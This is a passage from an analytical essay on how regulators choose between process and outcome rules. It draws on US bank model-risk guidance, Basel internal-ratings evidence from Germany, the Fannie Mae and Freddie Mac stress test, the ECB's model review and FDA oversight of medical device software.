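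Severe recessions are also too rare to show whether the Fed's models are accurate, and a stress test can be badly wrong, as the one for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was before 2008. Banks might also learn to game the test, because a bank that knows the Fed's models can buy assets whose losses the models underestimate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused regulators of having "handed Wall Street the answer key" in a letter on the committee's website (2025). The argument for disclosing the models is that outsiders can find errors only in models they can see.

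For several years the Fed judged banks on both process and outcome, so a bank could pass the outcome test and still fail on process, at least when an expert team reviewed its work. In 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's plan for paying out capital because of weaknesses in the bank's own projections of its losses and revenue, even though the bank had stayed above the minimum in the stress test.

### Why the same supervisors used both forms

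The risk view explains most of this pattern. Trading produces a new result every day, so a year of results is enough for a rough test of a trading model. Testing a model that predicts mortgage defaults may take a full economic cycle, and there may never be a market price to check a model that values an unusual security. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that banks should back-test long-range forecasts but, because the data take long to arrive, should also use early warning measures over shorter periods. They also warned that statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a bad model.

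Bank models also vary a good deal. A model that forecasts losses needs to be accurate, but one that ranks loan applicants needs to place the riskier ones lower. No single error limit would suit both. Coglianese and Lazer recommend a process rule in this situation.

If the risk view is right, regulators will set an accuracy standard for daily losses and a process rule for very rare ones. The back-test and SR 11-7 fit that pattern. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the Fed was building its own recession models around the time it wrote SR 11-7.

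The stress tests fit this pattern less neatly, because the Fed wrote an outcome rule even though losses in a severe recession are rare and hard to measure. It did so by building a proxy for them. The importance of the question seems to have mattered. Testing the capital of a few dozen large banks was worth hundreds of people's time, but nobody would build a competing version of every model those banks use.

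The capacity view also predicted that better-staffed supervisors would set accuracy standards and weaker ones would ask for documents. Instead, the three agencies used the same text. This is weak evidence against the view, because agencies that coordinate their guidance would use the same text even if their abilities differed.

### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the terms "validation" and "effective challenge" but softens nearly every instruction.

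| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with lighter steps for those that use few bank models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each bank model | At least once a year | Timing depends on its purpose, method and data |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, the bank documents this and adds other controls | An urgent business need can be enough, with more attention to limitations |
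| Inventory | Banks should keep a complete one | "Common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Detailed, covering design, data and tests | "Adequate" documentation is helpful |

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The Federal Reserve says it excluded them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers older kinds of AI.

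SR 26-2 states that non-compliance with the guidance will not bring supervisory criticism. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the agencies had already adopted regulations in 2021 that barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those regulations. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

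Now that the guidance is openly optional, the binding requirement on most bank models is the broad duty to be safe and sound, which counts as a general duty in the National Academies' grid. The agencies weakened a process rule and did not replace it with an outcome rule.

### A higher bar for criticism

The Fed changed how its examiners work at about the same time. In October 2025 it gave them a set of operating principles. Randall Guynn and Julie Williams, who run the Fed's supervision division, expanded these the following April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). They told examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks" and not to give excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation that don't threaten a bank's safety.

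An examiner can now issue a formal criticism on safety grounds only after concluding that the problem has caused significant harm to the bank's finances, or that leaving it alone would create a significant probability of such harm. The Fed is developing numerical tests for this. A loss large enough to leave the bank "less than well capitalized" would clearly be sufficient.

The new threshold restricts examiners rather than banks, and a bank that does not cross it has not shown that any of its models work. The change is therefore not a move to outcome rules, even though it concerns financial harm and may involve numbers.

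The threshold also makes the examiner's job harder. If a bank never validated its mortgage model, an examiner under the older approach could object to the missing validation. Now the examiner has to estimate how wrong the model might be, how many bad loans the bank might make because of it, and whether the losses would seriously hurt the bank. The estimate only has to be plausible, but making it still takes more statistical skill than noticing a missing validation.

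For other work, examiners must rely on the banks. When a bank says it has fixed a problem, Guynn and Williams direct examiners to rely on the bank's internal audit department to confirm the fix, if the department's checking looks satisfactory. Examiners may do their own checks only if internal audit is missing or ineffective, or hasn't checked the fix. They also aren't allowed to wait to see whether the fix lasts. Internal auditors know the bank well, but they work for it, so they have at least as much reason to be lenient as a third-party auditor whom the firm pays.

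The Fed has also mostly stopped "horizontal reviews", in which examiners study the same subject at several banks at once. This could weaken oversight of bank models. If one of five banks with similar loans predicts half the losses that the others do, examiners comparing all five would notice quickly, but an examiner who sees only that bank might not.

### What the staff cuts do to the hypothesis

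Warren's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Fed planned to shrink its supervision division by about 30 per cent over a year, from roughly 500 people to 350. These figures describe a reported plan for the division in Washington, while most of the Fed's examiners work at its 12 regional Reserve Banks. They also don't show how many of the people leaving could evaluate a bank model. Even so, technical capacity very probably fell.

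As its staff shrank, the Fed loosened its process rules and told examiners to give less weight to documentation. It kept the back-test and the stress tests, so if anything the balance of its rules shifted towards outcomes. This is the opposite of what the simple hypothesis predicts, which is that a regulator losing capacity should rely more on process rules and perhaps let them decline into documentation rules.

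The reversed view is more plausible, since a supervisor with fewer experts would struggle to judge how well banks have validated thousands of models. Relying on internal audit and exempting most smaller banks are sensible ways to save work. But the Fed also softened its approach to the largest banks, where it concentrates its resources, so a staff shortage probably doesn't explain the whole change.

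Politics explains the timing best, because three agencies with different staffs changed their approach together under new leaders. President Trump chose Michelle Bowman as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, and staff received her priorities on 6 August. The operating principles followed on 29 October, and the press reported the planned cuts to the division a day later. The OCC and FDIC moved in the same direction, issuing a joint rule on unsafe practices and formal criticisms in August 2026. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in an agency release (OCC, 2026) that financial risks should come before concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

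The case is still not a clean test of the effect of capacity, because the same leadership chose both the looser rules and the smaller staff. Officials who plan to require less of banks need fewer people to enforce the requirements. The case therefore provides little evidence about what a supervisor would do if it lost its statisticians against its will.

### Bowman's reasons and Barr's objections

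Bowman has said that supervisors should prioritize the problems that cause banks to fail. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the operating principles, she described the change as "sharpening" the focus of supervision rather than narrowing it. In a later speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose and that new kinds of AI may need a different approach. She also argued that guidance should not stop banks, especially small ones, from adopting useful technology.

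She is partly right about scope. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that drafts letters doesn't produce one. But SR 26-2 also excludes generative systems that do, such as one that estimates a borrower's chance of default.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who held Bowman's post before her, gave a speech called *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* on the day the Fed published the principles. Barr (2025) warned that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before dangerous risks built up. He objected to letting internal audit confirm a bank's fixes and to cutting back on horizontal reviews. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board releases memo regarding approach to bank supervision*, he also criticised the staff cuts but did not mention the principles by name.

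They disagree mainly about whether poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. If they usually are, examiners who must wait for a significant probability of significant harm will often act too late. But if most procedural faults never lead to serious harm, pursuing them leaves examiners less time to notice a bank that is taking on too much risk. A researcher could check whether banks with many criticisms of their models later lost more money than similar banks, but examination findings are confidential, so only the agencies could easily do this.

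### AI after the 2026 guidance

In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not seem to have published it by early December.

Meanwhile, the Fed and two other US regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have a more formal approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that their umbrella group published in September. In October, the Senate committee's top Democrat urged federal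 regulators to drop the higher bar for criticising banks because it could stop examiners from keeping up with AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its term for AI since a presidential order. The framework has 16 components, including a defined purpose for each system, human approval, testing and documentation. The OCC advises examiners to judge systems by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may need closer control than a sophisticated one that only helps staff write drafts.

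The framework sets no error rate or other result for a bank's AI to meet. It has the content of a process rule, as both the capacity view and the risk view would predict for a technology that supervisors are still learning to measure. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it creates no enforceable standards. A bank that kept no records of its AI systems would therefore not violate the framework, though it would violate a binding documentation rule.

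## When supervisors cannot check the results banks report

Banks' estimates of loan defaults take much longer to check than their trading forecasts, because most firms repay in most years and a bad loan may take several years to fail. Basel II, an international capital standard published in 2004, nevertheless let large banks use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they needed.

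This was an outcome rule in form, but each bank did its own measuring, as if each factory under an emissions limit built its own detector. Supervisors approved the banks' measurement methods, and banks had to validate them every year. The rule could work as intended only if supervisors could tell when a bank's measurements were too low.

### How a lower estimate cuts the requirement

Under Basel II's standard approach, a loan to a firm without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100 per cent, so it counts in full towards the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank needs capital worth 8 per cent of those assets, or €8 million for an unsecured loan of €100 million.

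Under the internal-ratings approach, the bank estimates the chance a borrower will default within a year and puts it into a formula that gives the risk weight. In the "foundation" version, regulators supply the other inputs, such as the share of the loan the bank would lose after a default. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates those too.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, calculate how a small error changes the capital a bank needs under the foundation version. If a bank puts the chance of default at 0.38 per cent, the risk weight is 65 per cent and the €100 million loan needs €5.19 million of capital. If the true chance is 0.54 per cent, the weight should be 76 per cent and the capital €6.09 million. The low estimate lets the bank hold €900,000 less capital, and nobody could prove it wrong from this one loan, because the borrower will almost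 certainly repay at either probability.

### Two banks, one borrower

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use internal ratings, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

The banks could not switch all their loans at once. Each bank submitted a plan, usually covering up to five years, and supervisors examined the bank's models for each portfolio before it could switch. Some portfolios switched later because the bank had too little data, and others because supervisors lacked the resources to examine everything at the same time. For several years, then, the same bank reported estimates for all these loans, but only the estimates for loans that had already switched determined its capital.

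The researchers compared these estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012, using the register in which the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, records loans of €1.5 million or more.

| Average, 2008–2012 | Loans under internal ratings | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight, using the internal-ratings formula | 49% | 59% |
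| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Loans with higher default rates carried lower risk weights. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The later version describes the internal-ratings loans more cautiously, as "at least as risky" as the others. Banks first recorded nearly the same losses for both groups, but final losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher under internal ratings.

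Averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower, so the main test compares banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. One bank's estimates determined its capital for the relevant portfolio, and another's did not yet do so. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a German firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined capital.

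Banks' estimates of default were also furthest off for the loans where underestimating reduced required capital the most. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering a low estimate reduces capital more than lowering a high one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the chance of default at 0.06 per cent on average, but 0.53 per cent of the borrowers defaulted. Using the actual rate would have raised the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from €1.90 to €6.10. In the riskiest quarter, it would have raised it only from €13.50 to €14.30. Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their internal-ratings loans, 76 per cent more than the rules required.

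The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio switched to internal ratings, the risk estimates for existing loans did not fall. Supervisors might have noticed if they had. The underestimates were mostly in new loans. A loan officer with doubts about a firm's management, for example, could leave those doubts out of the bank model's inputs. A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete for a borrower, the most optimistic one may win, so its new loans will include many borrowers it has overrated. But the banks charged higher interest on the internal-ratings loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

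### Why supervisors missed it

A rough calculation shows how hard the error was to spot. Suppose a bank has 500 loans and estimates their annual chance of default at 1.8 per cent when the true figure is 2.6 per cent. It expects 9 defaults a year and will average 13. A supervisor who wants at most a 5 per cent risk of accusing an accurate bank has to wait for a year with at least 15 defaults, which will happen about one year in three. If the supervisor pools ten such portfolios, the same kind of test catches the error about 98 per cent of the time. Both detection rates assume that firms default independently. In a recession many fail together, and a bank can blame the economy for the extra defaults.

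German supervisors examined bank models one at a time and had hundreds to get through. They also did not see the interest rates on the loans. Behn and colleagues pooled the data and worked out interest rates for part of the sample by matching loan balances with company accounts that the Bundesbank already held. The authorities could therefore have obtained much of the evidence, but they probably lacked people with the time and statistical training to put it together. The researchers did have hindsight, though, whereas a supervisor approving a bank model in 2007 could not look at defaults from 2012.

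Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors would have solved the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and expect that banks would have adapted to models built by supervisors too, though they did not test this. They also could not rule out that supervisors had grown too friendly with the large banks, in which case extra statisticians might have made little difference.

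### Supervisors with many banks to watch

Comparing countries gives a better idea of whether capacity mattered. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually got approval to use internal ratings. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5 per cent. For the average bank, that drop would raise the reported capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 per cent without any new capital.

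The fall was larger at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain from appearing safer. Before a failure or rescue, reported risk generally rose at banks that had not yet adopted internal ratings but fell at weakly capitalised banks that had.

Reported risk also fell further in countries where the legal framework for supervision was weak and in countries with many internal-ratings banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche measured the legal framework with an index of rules on external audit, including whether auditors must report misconduct to supervisors and whether supervisors can take legal action against auditors. These rules mostly concern legal authority, while the finding on thinly capitalized banks concerns their motive. The finding on the number of banks bears most directly on technical capacity, because it is the only one of the three that concerns how much attention a supervisor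 could give to each bank.

The number of banks a supervisor oversees is a poor measure of its technical capacity. A supervisor with 400 specialists and 20 banks can examine each bank more closely than one with 5 specialists and 2 banks, but counting only the banks makes it look weaker. Countries with many large banks may also differ in other ways, such as how hard the banks lobby. Mariathasan and Merrouche also took the number of supervisors per bank from a World Bank survey, but did not discuss their results for it. They did not measure whether supervisors could find a mistake in a bank's model.

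If the count does reflect capacity, the finding is about how well a rule worked after countries adopted it. It doesn't show that stretched supervisors chose a different kind of rule, because every bank in the sample was subject to the same international standard. The German delays come closer to the capacity view's prediction, since supervisors there held back the more demanding approach until they could examine the banks' models. But the supervisors were deciding when to apply a rule that others had written.

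### How much of the variation is real

A bank can report low risk weights without manipulating them. A bank that lends to strong firms should report less risk than one that lends to weak firms, and because the old categories were crude, better measurement could reasonably lower the total. The regulators who designed the internal-ratings approach also intended it to require slightly less capital on average, partly to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it.

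Some of the evidence supports this defence. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that well-capitalised banks increased their capital after approval, as they might if better measurement had revealed more risk. When they accounted for loan type, the average fall in risk weights was no longer statistically significant, but only 148 observations had the necessary detail, and the fall reappeared in a version without controls for each year. In Germany, bank models that supervisors had approved ranked borrowers better than those still awaiting approval, although a bank can rank its borrowers correctly and still underestimate all their default rates.

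The defence is weaker when banks assess the same loans. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite an exercise in which Britain's Financial Services Authority asked banks to assess a common portfolio, and the banks' answers implied a wide range of capital requirements. The German comparison of one firm at two banks also removes most real differences in risk. Bad luck during the financial crisis doesn't explain the German result well either. Banks underestimated defaults on internal-ratings loans in all five years, including the recovery, while the same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting approval for internal ratings were about right or too high.

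A gap between two banks' average risk weights is weak evidence that either bank is understating its risk. To find out whether one is, a supervisor needs loan-level data and several years of default records.

### A government model that nobody updated

A supervisor that distrusts firms' estimates can make its own. The US government did this for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages by mid-2008. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The agency spent almost ten years finishing the test, which took effect in 2002. Some prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard would have "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

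Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model or added new variables, such as credit scores, although lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, four to five times as many mortgages defaulted as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues found that a model with those variables, re-estimated every quarter, would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier.

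The test's hypothetical housing slump was also too mild. House prices in the test fell by 11 per cent from their peak, against 18 per cent in reality, and they rose for the first ten quarters, just when new mortgages become more likely to default. With the actual fall in prices and an updated model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because a test strict enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. The test also ignored loans the companies had yet to make, and mortgages from 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage.

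OFHEO evidently had the skill to build a sophisticated test, so a lack of expertise at the start doesn't explain the failure. Frame and colleagues suggest that the law made the test difficult to update by requiring the agency to disclose the model in full. OFHEO published every scenario, equation and parameter in the government's official journal, so any important change would have been an administrative burden. Publishing a test can help firms game it, as critics of the Fed's stress tests fear, but here it may have done harm by keeping the test the same while the mortgage market changed. A regulator can evidently lose its capacity to measure a risk even if its staff stay as skilled as before.

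### The European Central Bank sends inspectors

European supervisors added capacity after the rule was in place. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, and two years later it began reviewing the models they used to calculate capital. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The review was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had undertaken, and Behn and colleagues write that it involved around 100 staff.

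The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them serious. Among investigations of models for household and small-business loans, 67 per cent found at least one serious problem with the estimated chance of default. For models of how much a bank would lose after a default, the figure was 95 per cent. The ECB generally let banks keep using their models, but 74 per cent of its 253 decisions restricted how a bank could use a model or changed its output. It estimated that the restrictions and approved changes would raise risk-weighted assets under the reviewed models by 12 per cent, or about €275 billion. This reduced the banks' main capital ratio by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

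Some findings arose because national supervisors had read the same rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, not because a bank had understated its risk. Even so, the review fits the view that skilled supervisors keep a rule and enforce it more strictly. The internal-ratings approach stayed in place, and banks needed more capital because supervisors had looked closely at how banks applied it.

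The ECB's corrections also depended on the type of requirement. It often told banks to document, analyse or justify their methods better where the rules let them design their own, and was more likely to order a change where the rules were more prescriptive, as with calculating a default rate. So even an expert supervisor often asked for better documentation or analysis when it had no fixed standard to compare a bank with.

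Expertise couldn't make up for missing data either. Large companies and other banks rarely default, so banks had few cases from which to estimate their losses. Of the investigations of these portfolios, 96 per cent produced at least one serious finding. The ECB imposed limits on a number of these models. The Basel Committee's final Basel III standards of 2017 no longer allow banks to estimate losses after default for some such loans. The risk view predicts this, since the obstacle was how rarely these borrowers default.

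Moving supervision to the ECB changed both the number of specialists and the supervisors' distance from the banks. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against lending to the same firm than banks under local supervisors, who had treated larger institutions more favourably. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from distance rather than skill. Central supervision was more consistent, but they also found that banks' risk models lost information under it.

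### Cruder limits and what they cost

Regulators also limited how much a bank could gain from a low estimate. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures and ignores risk weights. Basel III set the minimum at 3 per cent. The output floor, part of the 2017 package, stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give.

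If we ignore differences in what counts as capital, a bank whose only assets are €100 billion of unsecured loans to unrated firms would need €8 billion of capital under the standard approach. If the bank's own models gave an average risk weight of 49 per cent, it would need only €3.9 billion, but the output floor would raise this to €5.8 billion. The leverage ratio requires €3 billion, so it has no effect here. It matters more for a bank that mostly holds assets with very low standard risk weights, such as government bonds.

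A supervisor can apply either limit without deciding whether the bank's estimates are right. Both limits are still outcome rules, whereas the simple hypothesis predicts that a regulator unable to verify results will write process rules. Regulators kept the existing process duties and added cruder outcome rules based on proxies they could measure.

Cruder limits can be worthwhile even if they are less accurate. Frame and colleagues report that from 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's capital requirement under OFHEO's elaborate stress test stayed below 2 per cent, while the flat minimum in the 1992 law was between 3 and 4.5 per cent. The flat minimum was stricter, but it didn't save the company either.

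The output floor mainly burdens banks that really are safe. Suppose a second bank lends €100 billion to firms so reliable that an honest estimate would require €1.9 billion of capital. The floor makes it hold €5.8 billion, the same as the bank that may have understated its risk. Riskier unrated firms pay more interest, and lending to them requires no extra capital until the floor stops binding, so the bank has less reason to prefer the reliable firms. Basel I, the 1988 standard, had the same flaw, and regulators introduced internal ratings partly to fix it.

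A floor can also be too low to correct the error it is meant to correct. The 2017 package doesn't let banks estimate a company's chance of default at less than 0.05 per cent. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the average estimate was 0.06 per cent, already above the floor, but the true rate was almost nine times higher.

Banks can also make a leverage ratio look better than it is. Mariathasan and Merrouche, who support using one, cite work by Huizinga and Laeven showing that banks overvalued property-linked assets during the financial crisis. Overvaluing an asset hides a loss that would have reduced the bank's capital, so a supervisor who ignores risk weights still needs someone who can value the assets.

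## How the FDA regulates medical device software

Makers of medical software run the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on, just as banks under Basel II measured the results that set their own capital requirements. Bank supervisors often could not tell when the banks' figures were too low. But the FDA examines the evidence for the riskier products before they go on sale, and it has its own software laboratory, so it should have some outcome rules if skilled regulators write them.

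### Rules for the maker and evidence about the product

The FDA regulates both how a company works and what it sells. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the agency first issued manufacturing rules for devices in 1978. In 1990 it began adding design controls, which Congress had authorised, and these took effect in June 1997. Design controls are process rules that require a maker to write down what a device has to do, check the design against those requirements, test the finished device, and approve and record later changes.

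The current version took effect on 2 February 2026, and inspectors switched to a new procedure the same day. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and specifically requires risk management. The FDA says it made the change to be consistent with other countries' regulators, so this is little evidence of what the agency can measure.

A maker that wants to sell riskier software also sends the FDA records of how it built the software, such as the hazard analysis, requirements, test results and a list of unfixed bugs. Under guidance from June 2023, which replaced a 2005 version, the FDA asks for more documentation when the risk is higher.

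Device makers usually submit evidence about the product itself to the FDA by one of two routes. In a "510(k)" submission, the maker argues that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can ask for a "De Novo" classification, and the FDA then writes requirements that apply to later devices of the same type. For software that detects a disease, the main evidence on either route is its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease that it clears.

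### Testing an eye-disease detector

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. A clinic without an eye specialist can use it to decide which patients to refer. IDx, the developer, applied for a De Novo classification on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised.

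Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the study. IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's answers. IDx could compare the software's answers with the experts' grades for 819 people. The rest had not completed the procedures, had images that the experts couldn't grade, or had no usable result from the software.

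The University of Iowa (2018) reported the counts from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Experts found disease | Experts found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged the patient | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software's sensitivity was 87.4 per cent and its specificity 89.5 per cent. Both exceeded the thresholds of 85 and 82.5 per cent that IDx had set in advance, partly to reflect regulatory requirements.

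The study was large enough to catch a moderately bad product. If the software detected only 80 per cent of cases, it would have had about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 85 per cent among 198 patients. The study was much better at detecting poor performance than the yearly back-test of banks' trading models. But it couldn't reliably detect small differences. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9 to 92.9 per cent, so the true figure could have been slightly below the 85 per cent threshold.

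The study's patients also differed from those of an ordinary clinic. IDx recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that it would find enough disease, and about a quarter of the people it analysed had it. In the study, 73 per cent of the patients the software flagged had the disease. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients had it, that figure would fall to about 48 per cent with the same sensitivity and specificity, so a much larger share of the people sent to eye specialists would be healthy.

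Under the capacity view, a skilled regulator would be expected to keep a private collection of scans and test products on it, but here the developer ran the study. Enrolling new patients served much the same purpose, because IDx could not have tuned its software to photographs that did not yet exist. The thresholds were also set in advance, and the readers did not know the software's answers, which left less room for the kind of optimism German banks showed about their borrowers.

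### An outcome rule without a fixed limit

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set "special controls" for later retinal software. These controls show how a regulator can treat different risks differently within one set of requirements.

| Risk | What the maker must provide | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses disease or raises false alarms | Clinical results with confidence intervals | Outcome, but with no fixed minimum |
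| Results vary with the user or camera | Clinical data on how much they vary | Outcome, but with no fixed minimum |
| Staff take poor photographs | A training programme and a test of its effect | Process and outcome |
| Part of the software fails | A hazard analysis and ways to manage the failure | Process |
| An attacker exploits a security flaw | A system for finding and managing flaws | Process |
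| An update changes the results | A protocol for judging which changes could matter | Process |

The special controls require makers to measure sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum for either. The thresholds of 85 and 82.5 per cent applied only to one study. A maker therefore must show a result, as under any outcome rule, but FDA reviewers decide case by case whether the result is good enough. This judgment takes more skill than comparing a result with a published limit.

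An Apple Watch feature shows why the agency might want this freedom. It uses the watch's light sensor to look for signs of high blood pressure over 30 days and notifies wearers who may have it. The FDA (2025) cleared the feature on 11 September 2025 with a sensitivity of 41.2 per cent and a specificity of 92.3 per cent. Apple (2025) says it validated the feature in a clinical study of over 2,000 participants.

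Suppose 1,000 people use the feature and 314 have high blood pressure, the proportion assumed in Apple's submission. The watch would notify 129 of the 314 and miss 185. It would also send false alerts to 53 of the other 686. Missing that many cases would be unacceptable for a specialist, but many of these people might otherwise not have been tested at all. Apple expects the feature to notify over a million people with undiagnosed high blood pressure in its first year.

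A fixed minimum sensitivity of 85 per cent would have kept the feature off the market. The FDA accepted a low sensitivity for a product that only prompts people to get checked, and the approved description warns that people who get no notification may still have high blood pressure. Some users will probably feel reassured anyway. A study of sensitivity can't measure the resulting harm, because it depends on what people do when the watch doesn't notify them.

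Apple legally had to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, and it chose Viz HCM, which looks for a heart-muscle disease in recordings that clinicians make in hospital. Viz HCM had a sensitivity of 68.4 per cent and a specificity of 99.1 per cent. Two products can therefore be legally equivalent even when they detect different diseases from different signals, with different error rates. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) had urged the FDA to clarify what equivalence means for software, mainly out of concern about makers that replace hardware with software and treat the two as carrying the same risks.

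### Infusion pumps and the agency's own engineers

Diagnostic programs make errors often enough to be counted in a study of a few hundred patients. The software that controls infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate, fails more rarely and in more varied ways. In its *White Paper* (2010), the FDA counted about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009. Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

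Many of the problems came from software. Some pumps registered a single press of the zero key as two, a fault called "key bounce" that could turn a dose of 20 millilitres into 200. In another case that Fu describes, a programming error shut down a pump, the pressure in the patient's skull rose, and the patient became brain-dead.

The FDA had usually looked at how a maker developed its software and how the whole device performed in tests. On a web page about its pump research, the FDA acknowledged that looking at the development process gives "only indirect insight" into the software's quality. Existing methods could comprehensively test only the simplest software systems, because tests short enough to be practical miss rare failures.

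The agency's engineers had meanwhile found another way to examine software, called static analysis, in which one program searches another's code for likely mistakes without running it. It can find, for instance, a place where a pump might write data beyond the memory set aside for it and overwrite something else. The FDA's laboratory began using the technique to investigate devices that had already failed, because investigators had previously had to read the code by hand, which is slow and difficult for people who did not write it. GrammaTech's *FDA’s Use of CodeSonar® Detailed in Embedded Systems Design* quotes this explanation from an article by Raoul Jetley of the FDA and Paul Anderson of GrammaTech, which sells a static analysis tool.

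Anderson later gave some results in *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*, an article in Medical Design Briefs. FDA investigators ran the tool on 200,000 lines of code from a widely used device, though he did not say whether it was a pump. The maker knew of 118 bugs from complaints. The tool found 82 of these and another 45 that nobody had reported.

The tool found 82 of the 118 bugs known from complaints, or 69 per cent. If it found the same share of all bugs, its total of 127 means there were roughly 183. Complaints and the tool together had revealed 163, so about 20 would still have been hidden. The number still hidden would be higher if some bugs are hard to find by any method, and lower if the tool is especially good at finding bugs that users rarely trigger.

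The work also took fairly little time. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* reports an FDA case study, possibly of the same device, in which the analysis took 210 person-hours, or about five weeks for one engineer, and revealed more than 100 defects. According to Anderson, the agency had not previously tried to judge code directly because it lacked the resources. If so, low capacity helped keep the FDA relying on process, as the capacity view predicts.

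### From code analysis to safety cases

In April 2010 the FDA wrote to every maker of infusion pumps and offered to analyse their code before they submitted a new or modified device for review. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, described the change in Xconomy's *A Newly Candid FDA on the Future Of Medical Device Regulation* (2010). The FDA normally identified a problem and left the company to solve it, but now it would lend its own experts. The agency had also worked with the University of Pennsylvania on generic pump software that companies could build on or compare with their own.

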